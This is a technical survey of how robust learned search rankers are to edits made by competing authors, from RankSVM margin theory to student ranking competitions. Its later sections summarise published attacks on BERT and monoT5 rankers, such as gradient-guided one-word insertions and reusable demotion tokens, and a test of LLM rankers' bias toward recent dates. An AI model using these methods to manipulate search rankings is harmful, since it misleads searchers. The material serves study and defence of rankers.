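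The last result holds in general. Once λ is large enough, every training pair has a score gap below 1, so the loss falls at a constant rate as each gap grows. The solution is then w = x̄/λ, where x̄ is the average of the difference vectors, so increasing λ further shortens w without changing its direction.

For a unit vector u, the average of u·x over the training pairs is u·x̄, which is greatest when u points along x̄. Very strong regularization therefore maximizes the mean robustness of the training pairs, if we count the robustness of a wrongly ordered pair as negative. In this example, weak regularization instead maximizes the robustness of the weakest pair. Someone worried about an attacker who can choose which pair to reverse would prefer the first row of the table to the last.

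### The margin and the weakest training pair

The strongest case for linking the length of w to robustness is hard-margin RankSVM, which applies when some linear function can order all the training pairs correctly. It finds the shortest w that gives every training pair a score gap of at least 1. This w also makes the smallest pairwise robustness among the training pairs as large as possible:

1. For a unit vector u that orders all the pairs correctly, let r be the smallest value of u·x over the pairs. This is the robustness of the weakest pair.
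2. Set w = u/r. Every pair then has a gap of at least 1, and the length of w is 1/r.
3. Conversely, if some w gives every pair a gap of at least 1, each pair has a robustness of at least 1/‖w‖.
4. Finding the largest r is therefore the same problem as finding the shortest w.

A shorter w means greater robustness here because the constraints keep the gaps at 1 or more. Without such a constraint or a fixed length for w, the problem makes no sense because, as *Iterative regularization in classification via hinge loss diagonal descent* (2022) points out for classifiers, one could enlarge the margin at will by rescaling any solution.

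Joachims showed that RankSVM is equivalent to a classification support vector machine (SVM) applied to the difference vectors, so results about SVMs carry over to it. One of these results shows especially clearly that the length of w is distinct from robustness. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, studied training with the logistic loss and no regularization on examples that a linear function can all classify correctly. In this case, gradient descent makes w longer without limit, while its direction converges to that of the hard-margin SVM.

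When a linear ranking function is trained this way on difference vectors, K grows without limit and the robustness of the weakest training pair slowly approaches its maximum. After t steps, the loss falls as 1/t, but the gap between the margin and its maximum shrinks only as 1/log t. The result is specific to gradient descent, and Soudry and colleagues note that adaptive methods such as Adam can converge to a different direction.

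*Generalization error in high-dimensional perceptrons* (2020) cites a proof that, on separable data, regularized SVMs and logistic regression also converge to the hard-margin direction as the regularization strength λ approaches zero. Soudry and colleagues add that, with the logistic loss, a λ above zero generally gives a different direction. With any λ above zero, the weakest training pair is therefore no more robust than it is in this limit.

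When no linear function orders all the training pairs correctly, some gaps must fall below 1. A training pair with a loss of ξ, where ξ is between 0 and 1, has a gap of 1 − ξ and a robustness of (1 − ξ)/‖w‖. Stronger regularization lowers ‖w‖ but may raise ξ. In the last row of the table, 1/‖w‖ is 6.26, but the two gaps are only 0.50 and 0.21, so both pairs are much less robust than that. Goren and colleagues treat a wider margin, 2/‖w‖, as a sign of a more stable function, but the width is informative only if most training pairs lie outside the margin.

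### Regularization as protection against the worst case

A theorem also connects regularization to robustness when the classes are not separable. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, consider an adversary who can move the training examples by a total distance of at most c, divided among them in any way. They prove that the SVM's total loss after the worst such change equals its original loss plus c‖w‖. Minimizing the penalized loss is therefore the same as minimizing the worst-case loss.

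Moving one example by a distance s raises its loss by at most s‖w‖, so a total movement of c can add at most c‖w‖. The adversary reaches this limit by applying all the movement to one example that is already on the wrong side, because its loss rises from the first step. If the classes are not separable, such an example exists for every w. If they are separable, the increase may be smaller than c‖w‖, since part of the movement may be needed to bring an example into the margin.

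For RankSVM, the examples are difference vectors, and an edit to one document moves the vector of every training pair that contains it. The theorem does not allow for this, but its upper limit is easy to adapt. Suppose that no document belongs to more than p training pairs and that the documents move by a total of M. The difference vectors then move by at most pM in total, so the loss summed over the training pairs rises by at most pM‖w‖. A pair in the wrong order has a loss of at least 1, so the number of training pairs in the wrong order after the edits is at most

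original loss + pM‖w‖.

This guarantee about order depends on the length of w, which is consistent with the scale objection because the loss also depends on that length. In the first row of the table, the original loss is 0 and ‖w‖ is 0.5. If the two pairs have no document in common, p is 1, and documents that move by a total of 1.9 can raise the loss to at most 0.95, so no pair can be in the wrong order. In the last row, the original loss is 1.29, so the bound cannot rule out an error even when M = 0. Shortening w strengthens the guarantee only while the loss rises by less than the penalty term falls.

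The theorem also indicates how strong regularization should be. In Xu and colleagues' formulation, c is the total disturbance to guard against, so its best value depends on how much the data vary, and stronger regularization is not always better. The usual Euclidean penalty assumes that disturbances are equally large in every direction. If they are not, a different penalty may protect better. To estimate the size and direction of the disturbance, Xu and colleagues suggest splitting the training examples in half and treating one half as a disturbed copy of the other. For a search engine, earlier and later versions of the same pages could provide a more direct estimate.

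### The variance conjecture

Goren and colleagues extend their claim to all learned ranking functions. Their "variance conjecture" is that functions with lower variance produce more robust rankings. A learned function's variance is how much it would differ if it had been trained on another sample of data. Regularization usually lowers variance but increases bias, a systematic error that remains whatever the sample. Goren and colleagues reason that stronger regularization of RankSVM gives a wider margin, lower variance and more robust rankings, and they expect the same relationship in other learned ranking functions. Their experiments with RankSVM and LambdaMART on student-edited documents support the conjecture.

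The reasoning has the same weakness as Corollary 2. Halving w divides the variance of the scores by four but leaves the order unchanged, so the conjecture is meaningful only if variance refers to differences in order or to normalized scores. The margin argument also does not apply to LambdaMART, which has no weight vector.

Variance also concerns changes to the training data, whereas ranking robustness concerns changes to the documents. A hand-written formula has zero variance because it does not depend on training data, but it may still rank documents by tiny differences. The conjecture, taken literally, is therefore false for some functions. It is more plausible as a tendency among functions trained for the same task on the same data.

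There is a reason to expect such a tendency for linear functions. The smallest change that makes a pair tie has size g/‖w‖ for the lower document and g/‖d₁ − d₂‖ for the weights. Dividing the first by ‖d₁ − d₂‖ and the second by ‖w‖ gives the same number, the cosine of the angle between w and d₁ − d₂. In relative terms, a pair is therefore equally robust to changes in the weights and in the lower document.

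The variance of the weights measures how far training on another sample would move them, not how far they could move before two documents changed order. Weights that hardly vary between samples can therefore still produce rankings in which a small change to the weights would reverse many pairs.

Testing the conjecture requires separate measurements of variance and robustness. To measure variance, one could train a function many times on different samples of queries, rank the same documents with each version, and count how often two versions order a pair differently. To measure robustness, one could then apply the same edits to the documents and count the reversals under each version. *The General Stability of Ranking* (2026) measures something close to variance for rankings based on weighted features. It samples reasonable changes to the weights and measures how similar the resulting rankings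 of the same items are. Its definition of stability complements that of Goren and colleagues, who change the documents and keep the weights fixed.

Goren and colleagues vary the strength of regularization, through the penalty on w for RankSVM and through the number of trees and leaves for LambdaMART. They assume that stronger regularization lowers variance but do not measure variance directly. Regularization also changes the function's direction or shape, so an increase in robustness might have little to do with variance. A stricter test would lower the variance in other ways, such as training on more queries or averaging several functions trained on different samples. If the conjecture is right, the same edits should cause fewer reversals in both cases. It would be in serious doubt if the number of reversals repeatedly stayed the same or rose.

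## Comparing RankSVM and LambdaMART on documents edited by competing authors

Goren and colleagues tested the variance conjecture, that ranking functions with lower variance produce more robust rankings, using records of a competition in which students edited short texts over several rounds to get them ranked first. The researchers ranked each round's texts with RankSVM and with LambdaMART, and measured how much the order changed from one round to the next.

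The researchers did not compute pairwise robustness because they considered it difficult to compare functions by their worst cases. The smallest change that reverses the order of two documents is indeed slow to find for a large sum of trees such as LambdaMART. Using real edits also ensures that every changed vector comes from a text somebody wrote. All the competing authors edit at once, so both documents in a pair can change, as they can on the Web.

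The results are limited by the edits these authors happened to try. A pair counts as stable if nobody made the small edit that would have reversed it.

### Measuring the change between two rankings

Let L be the ranking of a query's documents before the edits, and L′ the ranking after them. An author's document counts as the same item in both rankings, however much its text has changed.

Kendall tau distance is the share of document pairs that the two lists order differently. A list of five documents has 10 pairs, so each reversed pair adds 0.1. Top change is 1 if a different document comes first in L′, and 0 otherwise.

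Kendall tau distance counts a reversal at the bottom of the list as much as one at the top, although searchers are far more likely to notice the latter. Rank-biased overlap, which Webber, Moffat and Zobel introduced in 2010, corrects for this. It measures similarity, so a higher value means a more stable ranking. For each depth k, let A(k) be the share of the top k documents in L that are also among the top k in L′. The overlap is then

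(1 − p)·[A(1) + p·A(2) + p²·A(3) + …],

where p is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly the weights shrink. Goren and colleagues used p = 0.7, which puts 30 percent of the weight on the first position alone.

The table shows how changes in a list of five affect the three measures. The overlap is calculated by counting agreement beyond the fifth position as complete.

| Change to the list | Kendall tau distance | Top change | Rank-biased overlap |
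|---|---|---|---|
| Top two documents swap | 0.1 | 1 | 0.70 |
| Bottom two documents swap | 0.1 | 0 | 0.97 |
| Last document moves to the top | 0.4 | 1 | 0.52 |
| Whole list turns upside down | 1.0 | 1 | 0.37 |
| Random new order, on average | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.55 |

The last row gives the baseline for a function whose new ranking is unrelated to its old one. Such a function would still keep half the pairs in the same order and the same document on top one time in five.

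### Giving more weight to reversals after small edits

None of these measures takes account of how much the authors changed. A reversal after two tiny edits is stronger evidence of fragility than one after two complete rewrites. Goren and colleagues therefore also count each reversed pair with a weight of 1/(δ + 1), where δ is the amount of change in the two documents. If their vectors move by v₁ and v₂, there are three versions of δ:

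- the sum, ‖v₁‖ + ‖v₂‖;
- the difference, | ‖v₂‖ − ‖v₁‖ |;
- the relative change, ‖v₂ − v₁‖.

Suppose one document moves by (0.6, 0.8) and the other by (−0.6, −0.8). Each change has size 1, so their sizes sum to 2 and differ by 0. The relative change is the length of (−1.2, −1.6), which is also 2. The corresponding weights are therefore 1/3, 1 and 1/3.

| Changes to the two documents | Weight by sum | Weight by difference | Weight by relative change |
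|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, −0.8) | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, 0.8) | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |
| (0.6, 0.8) and no change | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The difference form is the hardest to justify because it treats two large rewrites of equal size the same as no change, even when they move the documents in opposite directions.

The relative form fits linear functions best, because under them only v₂ − v₁ affects the order of a pair. A reversal requires ‖v₂ − v₁‖ to exceed the pair's robustness, so every reversal observed under RankSVM gives an upper bound on that pair's robustness. For LambdaMART, the size of the observed change is an upper bound only if the higher-ranked document did not change. Pairs that keep their order give neither an upper nor a lower bound, and they add nothing to the weighted measures, however much their documents changed.

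Goren and colleagues calculate the weighted Kendall tau distance by adding up the weights of all the reversed pairs. They do not divide by the total weight of all pairs, which would keep the result between 0 and 1, because the size of the edits can then cancel out. For example, if a list has only two documents and their order is reversed, the pair's weight is divided by itself, and the result is 1 however large the edits were. Without the division, the measure has no upper limit and tends to grow with the length of the list. The weighted top change is based on how much the old and new top documents changed.

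The weights also depend on the units of the features, because of the 1 in the denominator. Two reversals with changes of 1 and 3 have weights of 1/2 and 1/4, so the first counts twice as much as the second. If every feature is measured in units a tenth as large, the changes become 10 and 30, and the ratio of the weights rises to 2.8. In units ten times as large as the original, the weights are 0.91 and 0.77, and the measure hardly differs from a plain count of reversals.

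### The student competition

The documents come from a competition that Raifer, Raiber and colleagues (2017) describe in *Information Retrieval Meets Game Theory*. They organized it because authors' responses to rankings are hard to study on the Web. Pages appear and vanish, search engines keep changing their indexes and ranking functions, and many important edits concern links or other signals outside the text. In the competition, authors could change only the content and could not see the ranking function.

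Each of the 31 queries had its own match over eight rounds. The queries were titles of topics from TREC, a series of retrieval evaluations, and had a clear commercial intent. Each of the 52 students took part in three matches, so every query had five or six authors. At the start, they received the query and an example relevant document. From the second round on, they also saw the previous ranking and the full text of every competing document. They wrote plain text of at most 150 terms and earned bonus points towards their course grade for ranking high.

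Over the eight rounds, the students submitted 1,279 documents, of which 897 were unique. Annotators judged 1,113 of the 1,279 (87 percent) relevant, but the share fell as the competition went on.

Raifer and colleagues found that authors mainly imitated earlier winners, gradually making their documents more similar to them. They also gave a game-theoretic reason for this imitation. If authors know only that the score has a single peak along some scale, and want to minimize their regret at not having known the ranking function, there is an equilibrium in which the losers of each round move closer to its winner.

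Imitation brings documents closer together. Under a linear ranking function, the pairwise robustness of two documents is at most the distance between them, so imitation tends to lower the maximum robustness of a pair.

### Training and comparing the two rankers

The competition ranked documents with LambdaMART, adjusted to penalize those that at least four of five annotators had marked as spam or stuffed with keywords, that duplicated content from the previous round, or that were too similar to the initial example. Goren and colleagues discarded these rankings and ranked the recorded documents again with their own functions so that the adjustments could not affect the measurements.

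Both functions were trained on ClueWeb09, a large collection of Web pages, with 200 TREC queries, because the competition had produced too few documents to train on. Of the 26 features, 25 came from the competition. The other was a quality score that started at 100 and dropped by 20 for each annotator who labeled the document as spam or keyword-stuffed.

They chose each function's settings by ranking quality, measured by NDCG over the top 20 results, on a quarter of the training queries. Choosing them by robustness would have required more rounds than the competition had. For LambdaMART, they considered 25 or 50 trees with 250 or 500 leaves each.

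For each query, the study compared each round's ranking with the next round's. Eight rounds give seven comparisons per query, or 217 in all. Both functions ranked the same documents, described by the same features in the same units, so every edit was the same size for both, and the functions could differ only in which pairs they reversed.

### RankSVM's rankings changed less

RankSVM was more robust on every measure, and all the differences in robustness were statistically significant.

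| Measure | RankSVM | LambdaMART |
|---|---|---|
| Kendall tau distance | 0.264 | 0.343 |
| Weighted by sum | 0.874 | 1.204 |
| Weighted by difference | 1.505 | 2.071 |
| Weighted by relative change | 1.008 | 1.399 |
| Top change | 0.401 | 0.599 |
| Weighted by sum | 0.133 | 0.213 |
| Weighted by difference | 0.219 | 0.361 |
| Weighted by relative change | 0.153 | 0.246 |
| Rank-biased overlap (higher is more stable) | 0.703 | 0.613 |

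In a list of five, these distances mean that about 2.6 pairs reversed per round for RankSVM and 3.4 for LambdaMART, compared with 5 for a random new order. Neither ranking was stable. LambdaMART's overlap of 0.613 is not far above the 0.55 that a random order would give if the rankings are treated as agreeing completely beyond the fifth position.

The top document changed in 87 of the 217 comparisons under RankSVM and in 130 under LambdaMART. Goren and colleagues also report the percentage of cases in which the top document changed more under one function than under the other. They describe these as percentages of queries, but the figures match whole numbers of the 217 comparisons and not of the 31 queries. If they are percentages of comparisons, the top document changed under both functions in 63 comparisons, under neither in 63, only under LambdaMART in 67 and only under RankSVM in 24.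 RankSVM therefore clearly tended to be more stable, but with many exceptions.

Weighting by the size of the edits widens the difference between RankSVM and LambdaMART. RankSVM's Kendall tau distance is 23 percent lower than LambdaMART's without weights, and 27 or 28 percent lower with them. For top change, the difference grows from 33 percent to about 38 percent. So the reversals under RankSVM tended to follow somewhat larger edits than those under LambdaMART.

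The weights also indicate roughly how large the edits were. Dividing the top change weighted by sum by the plain top change gives an average weight of about 0.33 for RankSVM and 0.36 for LambdaMART. A combined change of about 2 units in the two documents would produce such a weight. A single annotator's label moves the quality score by 20 points, so a typical change this small suggests that the features had been rescaled.

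RankSVM's robustness did not come with worse rankings. Its mean average precision, which rewards placing relevant documents early, was 0.846, compared with 0.825 for LambdaMART, and its NDCG over the top five was 0.854, compared with 0.837. Neither difference was significant. However, these scores are weak evidence about the trade-off between robustness and quality, because most of the documents were relevant and almost any order would have scored well.

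### Robustness and the strength of regularization

RankSVM and LambdaMART differ too much for a comparison between them to isolate the effect of variance, so Goren and colleagues also varied the regularization of each function separately.

For RankSVM, they tried 189 values of c, a parameter that multiplies the training loss, so a larger c means weaker regularization and usually a longer weight vector. They then excluded every function whose weight vector had a length ‖w‖ of 15 or more, because their values of c had produced too many functions with lengths just above 15. Among the remaining 71 functions, shorter weight vectors went with more stable rankings. The Pearson correlation of ‖w‖ was 0.889 with Kendall tau distance, −0.841 with rank-biased overlap and 0.567 with top change.

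With all 189 functions included, the Pearson correlation for Kendall tau distance was still 0.806, but the Spearman correlation was only 0.33. Pearson's coefficient measures how closely the points follow a straight line, while Spearman's uses only their order. When many functions have nearly equal ‖w‖, their order is close to arbitrary, which can lower Spearman's coefficient a great deal while hardly affecting Pearson's. This is a fair reason for leaving those functions out, although it removes 118 of the 189. The low Spearman value also indicates that a small difference in ‖w‖ is a poor predictor of which function is more robust.

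All the correlations were statistically significant, but the tests assume that the functions are independent observations. The functions were versions of one function, trained on the same queries and applied to the same documents, so they provide weaker evidence than the same number of independent functions would.

The scale objection is that shortening w without changing its direction leaves every ranking unchanged. The correlation is consistent with this, because stronger regularization must also have changed the direction of w, and on these documents the new directions gave more stable rankings.

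For LambdaMART, Goren and colleagues increased the number of trees and leaves together, in 30 steps from 150 trees with 5 leaves each to 440 trees with 150 leaves each. Larger ensembles were less robust. Ensemble size had a Spearman correlation of 0.725 with Kendall tau distance, −0.600 with rank-biased overlap, and 0.506 with top change. Because the trees and leaves increased together, the experiment cannot separate their effects.

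Among the versions of top change, the relative form had the highest Pearson correlation with regularization for both functions, 0.656 for RankSVM and 0.577 for LambdaMART. Weighting raised the correlations of Kendall tau distance for LambdaMART but slightly lowered the Pearson correlation for RankSVM.

Stronger regularization also improved both functions' rankings on the competition documents. On ClueWeb09, where many more documents are irrelevant, it improved LambdaMART's rankings too, but RankSVM's were best when ‖w‖ was about 5 and got worse when stronger regularization made ‖w‖ smaller. Stability alone is no reason to prefer a function, because one that gave every document the same score and sorted by identifier would have a Kendall tau distance of zero.

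### Other explanations for the difference

One possible explanation is that the students were competing under LambdaMART. They did not know this, but they saw its rankings after every round and could learn which edits raised a document's rank. Goren and colleagues' version of LambdaMART shared 25 features with the competition's ranker and was trained on the same collection, so those edits probably affected it more than they affected RankSVM.

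Ranking the recorded documents again cannot remove this bias, because authors react to the rankings they see. *Driving the Herd* (2021) studied this reaction in five-round competitions among 100 students. In some competitions, the organizers kept their own document in first place to see whether the students would make their documents more like it. If RankSVM had ranked the original competition, the students would have seen different winners and probably copied different texts. A fairer test would run one competition under each function and apply both functions to both sets of documents. If each function were less stable on the documents from its own competition, much of the reported difference would come from the choice of ranker in the original competition.

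The shape of the functions may also matter, regardless of variance. Suppose an author imitates a winner by moving a document's feature vector part of the way towards the winner's. Under a linear function, the new score lies between the two old ones, so the document cannot overtake the winner unless the winner also changes. A sum of trees can let the document overtake an unchanged winner. For example, the earlier function with two splits gives 2 points if the first feature exceeds 5 and 1 point if the second exceeds 3. A winner at (6, 1) scores 2 and a loser at (4.8, 4) scores 1. If the loser moves a quarter of the way towards the winner, it reaches (5.1, 3.25) and scores 3. Goren and colleagues did not test this explanation, but imitation was the main strategy in their data.

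The study did not measure variance, but assumed that LambdaMART has more of it because it is not linear. Because the study compared only two families of functions, its results fit the variance conjecture but cannot distinguish it from explanations based on steps in the score or on the competing authors' target.

Some of the reversals may also have been correct. The share of relevant documents fell during the competition, and a ranker should demote a text that its author has filled with keywords. Kendall tau distance counts even a correct demotion as instability. Goren and colleagues left the effect of edits on relevance to later work, so their results cannot show which function's changes in order were better justified.

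The lists were short and contained only documents by competitors who had started from the same example. A real result page also contains pages whose authors are not competing for the query, and a search engine ranks thousands of candidates below the ones shown. The 31 queries were not fully independent, since each student wrote for three of them.

The top-ranked document also changes often outside the classroom. *Studying Ranking-Incentivized Web Dynamics* (2020) ranked past versions of ClueWeb09 pages with a standard language-model method, which scores a page by how well its word frequencies match the query. Very few pages held first place for more than a few time intervals. The study had no direct evidence that the pages' authors were competing for these queries, although their edits resembled the students' edits.

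### Later competitions with neural rankers and language models

Search engines now rely heavily on neural rankers, and authors can have a language model rewrite their pages. Later competitions have included both neural rankers and model-written pages, but they mostly don't report how much a ranked list changes from one round to the next.

*Content-Based Relevance Estimation in Retrieval Settings with Ranking-Incentivized Document Manipulations* (Vasilisky, Kurland and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work in which a simple language-model method gave better and more robust rankings than neural methods on documents edited by competing authors. The paper's own experiments don't measure robustness. Vasilisky and colleagues use past versions of the documents to estimate which content authors added to rank higher, and try to rank each document by the rest.

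In *Ranking-Incentivized Document Manipulations for Multiple Queries*, Nachimovsky, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2024) ran four competitions, two with LambdaMART and two with BERT, a neural language model. One competition for each ranker allowed the students to use generative AI tools. The 84 students competed over ten rounds on 30 topics, alongside bots that wrote with GPT-3.5. Each topic had three differently worded queries, and the bonus depended on a document's median result across them, so doing well on two was enough.

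Nachimovsky and colleagues report rank-biased overlap between the rankings for different wordings of a topic within the same round. The overlap was consistently lower for BERT than for LambdaMART. Among documents that won at least one of a topic's three queries, about two thirds won all three under LambdaMART, compared with less than 9 percent under BERT. BERT's order was therefore much more sensitive to the wording of the query, but this does not establish that it was more sensitive to edits of the documents. Nachimovsky and colleagues also used p = 0.9, which gives more weight to lower ranks, so their overlap values are not comparable with those of Goren and colleagues.

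The competitions also suggest that AI tools change how authors edit. Students who worked without them wrote documents much more similar to those of the previous round, and this held for both winners and losers. If AI tools lead to larger rewrites, plain counts of reversals will make a ranker look less robust than it would with human authors, even if its pairs are no easier to reverse. Measures that account for edit size would then matter more than they did in 2018.

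The order may also never settle when authors compete for several queries. In a simplified game, Nachimovsky and colleagues assume that an author divides a document's emphasis between queries, and that the document scores highest for a query when that query gets a certain share p of the emphasis. With two authors and three queries, no set of documents is stable if p is more than one half, because at least one author can always gain by editing again. A more robust function would require larger edits for each reversal, but authors would still have an incentive to make them.

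Other experiments measure how far a single document rises. In *White Hat Search Engine Optimization using Large Language Models*, Bardas, Mordo and colleagues (2025) had bots built on a language model edit one document at a time, and divided each document's gain in rank by the largest possible gain. A document that rises from fourth place to second scores 2/3. On the documents from the 2017 competition, ranked by LambdaMART, the two best bots averaged 0.345 and 0.315. On documents from a competition under E5, a neural ranker that compares embeddings, the same bots averaged 0.241 and 0.341.

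These numbers are not enough to tell which ranker is more robust, because the two competitions had different queries and different numbers of authors, and a document's promotion depends on edits to competing documents as well as its own. Bardas and colleagues also do not report how many pairs reversed. The number of ranks a document moved would equal the number of reversed pairs if only that document had changed, but the students' documents changed too.

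In *RLRF*, Mordo, Dekel and colleagues (2025) replaced the human authors with language models. They trained the models on pairs of texts that a ranker had placed high and low, then had them compete against untrained models over several rounds. Three of the rankers compared embeddings, and the fourth was BM25, a classical formula based on word counts. The trained models consistently beat the untrained ones, including under rankers they had not been trained for. Edits learned from one ranker can therefore succeed under another, which makes it less artificial to test RankSVM on documents written for LambdaMART. The bias remains, however, because such edits may still work best on the ranker they were learned from. Mordo and colleagues judge the models by how well their documents rank, which measures the models' skill as authors more than the stability of the ranked list.

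The data for a comparison like that of 2018 already exist. Nachimovsky and colleagues have published their documents, and *A Multi-Agent Perspective on Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) uses four public competition datasets, two with four rounds and two with ten. One could rank successive rounds of these documents with LambdaMART, BERT and E5 and count the reversals under each. Kendall tau distance, top change and rank-biased overlap could be used unchanged, but the weighted forms would need a new definition of δ, because each ranker represents the documents in a different space. Measuring the edits in the text itself would give the same scale for all three rankers.

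## Measuring reversals by edits to the text

For a neural ranker, which reads the text itself, we can measure a change to a document by counting the edited words. For a query q and two documents with f(d₁) ≥ f(d₂), we can define

ρ_edit(f; d₁, d₂, q) = the smallest number of word edits that make d₂ score above d₁.

This definition replaces the norm in the feature-space definition with a count of edits. Because the count is a whole number, a minimum exists whenever some combination of edits reverses the pair, but it is hard to find in practice.

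### Found edits as upper bounds

The value depends on which edits we allow, such as inserting any word, replacing any word, or replacing words only with synonyms. As with constraints on features, narrowing the set of allowed edits can raise the value or leave it unchanged.

The size of an edit can also be measured as the share of words that change, or as the loss of similarity between the old and new texts. Researchers usually measure similarity by turning both texts into embeddings and computing the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when the embeddings point the same way. These measures can order edits differently, because replacing ten words with close synonyms may change the meaning of a sentence far less than inserting the single word "not". The cosine also depends on the model that produces the embeddings, and it may stay close to 1 after a change that any reader would notice.

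An exhaustive search soon becomes impossible as the number of replaced words grows. Passages in MS MARCO, a widely used collection of Web passages, average 58 words. For a passage of that length and a vocabulary of 30,000 words, replacing one word gives about 1.7 million different texts, and replacing two gives about 1.5 trillion. Researchers therefore try only a small fraction of the possible edits. If they find an edit that reverses a pair, its size is an upper bound on the size of the smallest such edit. A failed search gives no bound, because an untried edit might work.

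Most studies count an attack as successful if the document rises by at least one rank. To rise, it must overtake the document directly above it, so each success reverses at least that pair. The success rate for a given number of edits is therefore a lower bound on the share of documents that could overtake the one directly above them with that many edits. It does not show how many edits a document would need to overtake a particular document higher up.

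### Early counts of reversed pairs

Raval and Verma (2020), in *One word at a time*, looked for changes of one, three or five words that would push a relevant document down the list. Each test query had 5 relevant and 45 non-relevant documents, and the search edited only relevant documents in the top five. The search needed the ranker's scores but not its parameters. For each edited document, they counted the non-relevant documents that it fell below. Since only one document changed, this is the number of pairs in which the edit moved a relevant document from above a non-relevant one to below it.

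The table gives the average counts for three neural rankers that are older than BERT. WikiQA is a collection of questions with short answers.

| Ranker | MS MARCO, one word | MS MARCO, three words | WikiQA, one word | WikiQA, three words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRMM | 0.9 | 3.9 | 2.4 | 4.0 |
| Duet | 8.1 | 13.0 | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| KNRM | 11.5 | 18.6 | 1.6 | 2.6 |

KNRM is the most fragile ranker on MS MARCO and the least fragile on WikiQA. Raval and Verma suggest that the longer passages in MS MARCO give an attacker more opportunities. This could explain the higher counts for Duet and KNRM, but not the lower count for DRMM. They also observe that more precise rankers were harder to attack. DRMM fits this pattern, with the highest precision of the three on MS MARCO and the lowest on WikiQA, but three rankers on two collections are too few to establish a general relationship.

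The results depended as much on the allowed edits as on the ranker. One version of the search penalized replacement words that were far in meaning from the originals. With one changed word on MS MARCO, this penalty reduced the count for Duet from 8.1 to 0.4, but for KNRM only from 11.5 to 6.2. The penalty therefore makes Duet look almost immune, when it would otherwise look nearly as fragile as KNRM.

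Wang, Lyu and Anand (2022), in *BERT Rankers are Brittle*, tested BERT with full access to its parameters. They measured edits in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model processes. On MS MARCO passages, three well-chosen tokens at the start were enough, on average, to lift a passage from below rank 50 into the top three, or to drop a high-ranked passage to rank 94 or lower in a list of 100. The same number of random tokens had much less effect so, as with images, ordinary noise is a poor guide to the worst case.

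The position of the added tokens also made a large difference. On the longer Web pages of ClueWeb09, adding five tokens at the start shifted documents by about 80 ranks, far more than adding five elsewhere. BERT accepts at most 512 tokens, and the researchers cut longer documents at that point, so replacing words after the cut could not change the score.

Some tokens also worked for many unrelated queries, so an attacker who knew them would not need a new search for each one. Adding the five tokens that recurred most often in the demotion attacks lowered the top-ranked documents by 83 ranks on average.

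### How often a single word is enough

*One Word is Enough* tests how often a one-word edit is enough to change the rankings produced by BERT and monoT5, a ranker built on the language model T5. For 43 queries from 2019 and 54 from 2020, each ranker reordered the top 100 passages from BM25. The attacks inserted or substituted a single word close in meaning to the query as a whole. Two of the search methods used simple rules and needed no access to the ranker. Another used the ranker's gradients, which measure how strongly the ranking objective responds to a small change at each position in the text.

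The paper introduces two metrics. Perturbation Percentage is the average share of a document's tokens that an attack changes. Interval Success Rate is the success rate calculated separately for each range of ranks, from 11–20 down to the end of the list, leaving out the top ten because those documents have little room to rise.

The table gives success rates on the 2019 queries. PRADA is an earlier attack that replaces several words with synonyms.

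| Search method | BERT | monoT5 |
|---|---|---|
| One word inserted at a fixed position | 56.6% | 57.5% |
| One word substituted for a similar word | 38.1% | 53.8% |
| One word inserted with the help of gradients | 91.0% | 65.2% |
| PRADA, several words | 96.7% | 69.8% |

On average, the gradient method changed 1.5 percent of the tokens for BERT and 1.2 percent for monoT5, or fewer than two tokens per document. PRADA changed 12.3 and 9.7 percent, respectively. The gradient method's single-word edits also preserved more similarity to the original text, with an average cosine of 0.97 on BERT, compared with 0.87 for PRADA's edits.

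BERT looks better under substitution and monoT5 looks better under the gradient method, so these rates do not settle which ranker is more robust. Each success rate is a lower bound on the share of attacked documents that could overtake their nearest rival with one word, so the highest rate for each ranker is the most informative. That rate is 91 percent for BERT and 65 percent for monoT5. The true shares may be closer together, because gradients may be better at finding weak points in BERT than in monoT5. The average gain in rank was similar, at 13.0 for BERT and 11.8 for monoT5. Each rank gained is a reversed pair, and one word is an upper bound on the smallest change that reverses it.

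The Interval Success Rate peaks at about ranks 40 to 80. This may be because, as *One Word is Enough* suggests, passages near the top already have scores close to the maximum, while those near the bottom are too remote from the query for one word to help. Score gaps may also contribute, since a success requires overtaking only the next document, which is easier where scores are close together. Comparing the gaps at different ranks with the increases in score would help to separate these explanations.

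### Adding a date to every passage

One can also make the same edit in every case and count the reversals, rather than search for the smallest edit. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) did this in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* for large language models that compare two passages directly. These models do not score each passage separately, so there is no score gap to measure, but one can still check whether their preference changes.

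The experiment used pairs of passages that human judges had put at the same level of relevance for one of 53 queries. It had three steps:

1. The model chose the more relevant passage of the pair.
2. The researchers added a publication date in 1980 to the start of the preferred passage and a date in 2025 to the start of the other.
3. The model chose again, with the passages in the same order as before.

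The reversal rate is the number of pairs for which the preference changed, divided by the number of pairs with a valid answer both times. The researchers calculated this rate for each query and then averaged the rates.

| Model | All pairs | Irrelevant pairs | Highly relevant pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B | 25.2% | 21.9% | 23.7% |
| LLaMA3-70B | 21.0% | 11.3% | 29.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.1% | 9.9% | 13.1% |
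| Qwen2.5-72B | 8.9% | 5.8% | 11.3% |

The larger model in each family was more stable overall, but LLaMA3-70B was less stable than LLaMA3-8B on highly relevant pairs. Family mattered more than size: the small Qwen model had a lower reversal rate than the large LLaMA model at every level of relevance. All four models date from 2024, so the rates may not apply to newer ones. In a separate experiment with whole lists, all seven models that Fang and colleagues tested, including GPT-4o, moved passages with newer dates towards the top.

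The design probably finds more reversals than a random sample of pairs would, because a model's preference between equally relevant passages is likely to be weak and both dates favor the passage it did not originally choose. The researchers did not test a neutral prefix or the same date on both passages, so some reversals may come from the added text rather than the dates. The fixed order of the passages could have the opposite effect, since a model that always chose the first passage would have a reversal rate of zero.

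### What a top-K certificate guarantees

A small edit may reverse a pair even if a search failed to find one or the reversal rate is low. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Ranking Attack for Neural Ranking Models*, try to prove that no such edit exists. They call a ranker certified top-K robust on a query's list if no document below rank K can enter the top K through any edit within a stated budget. Their budget lets an author replace any number of words, but only with listed synonyms.

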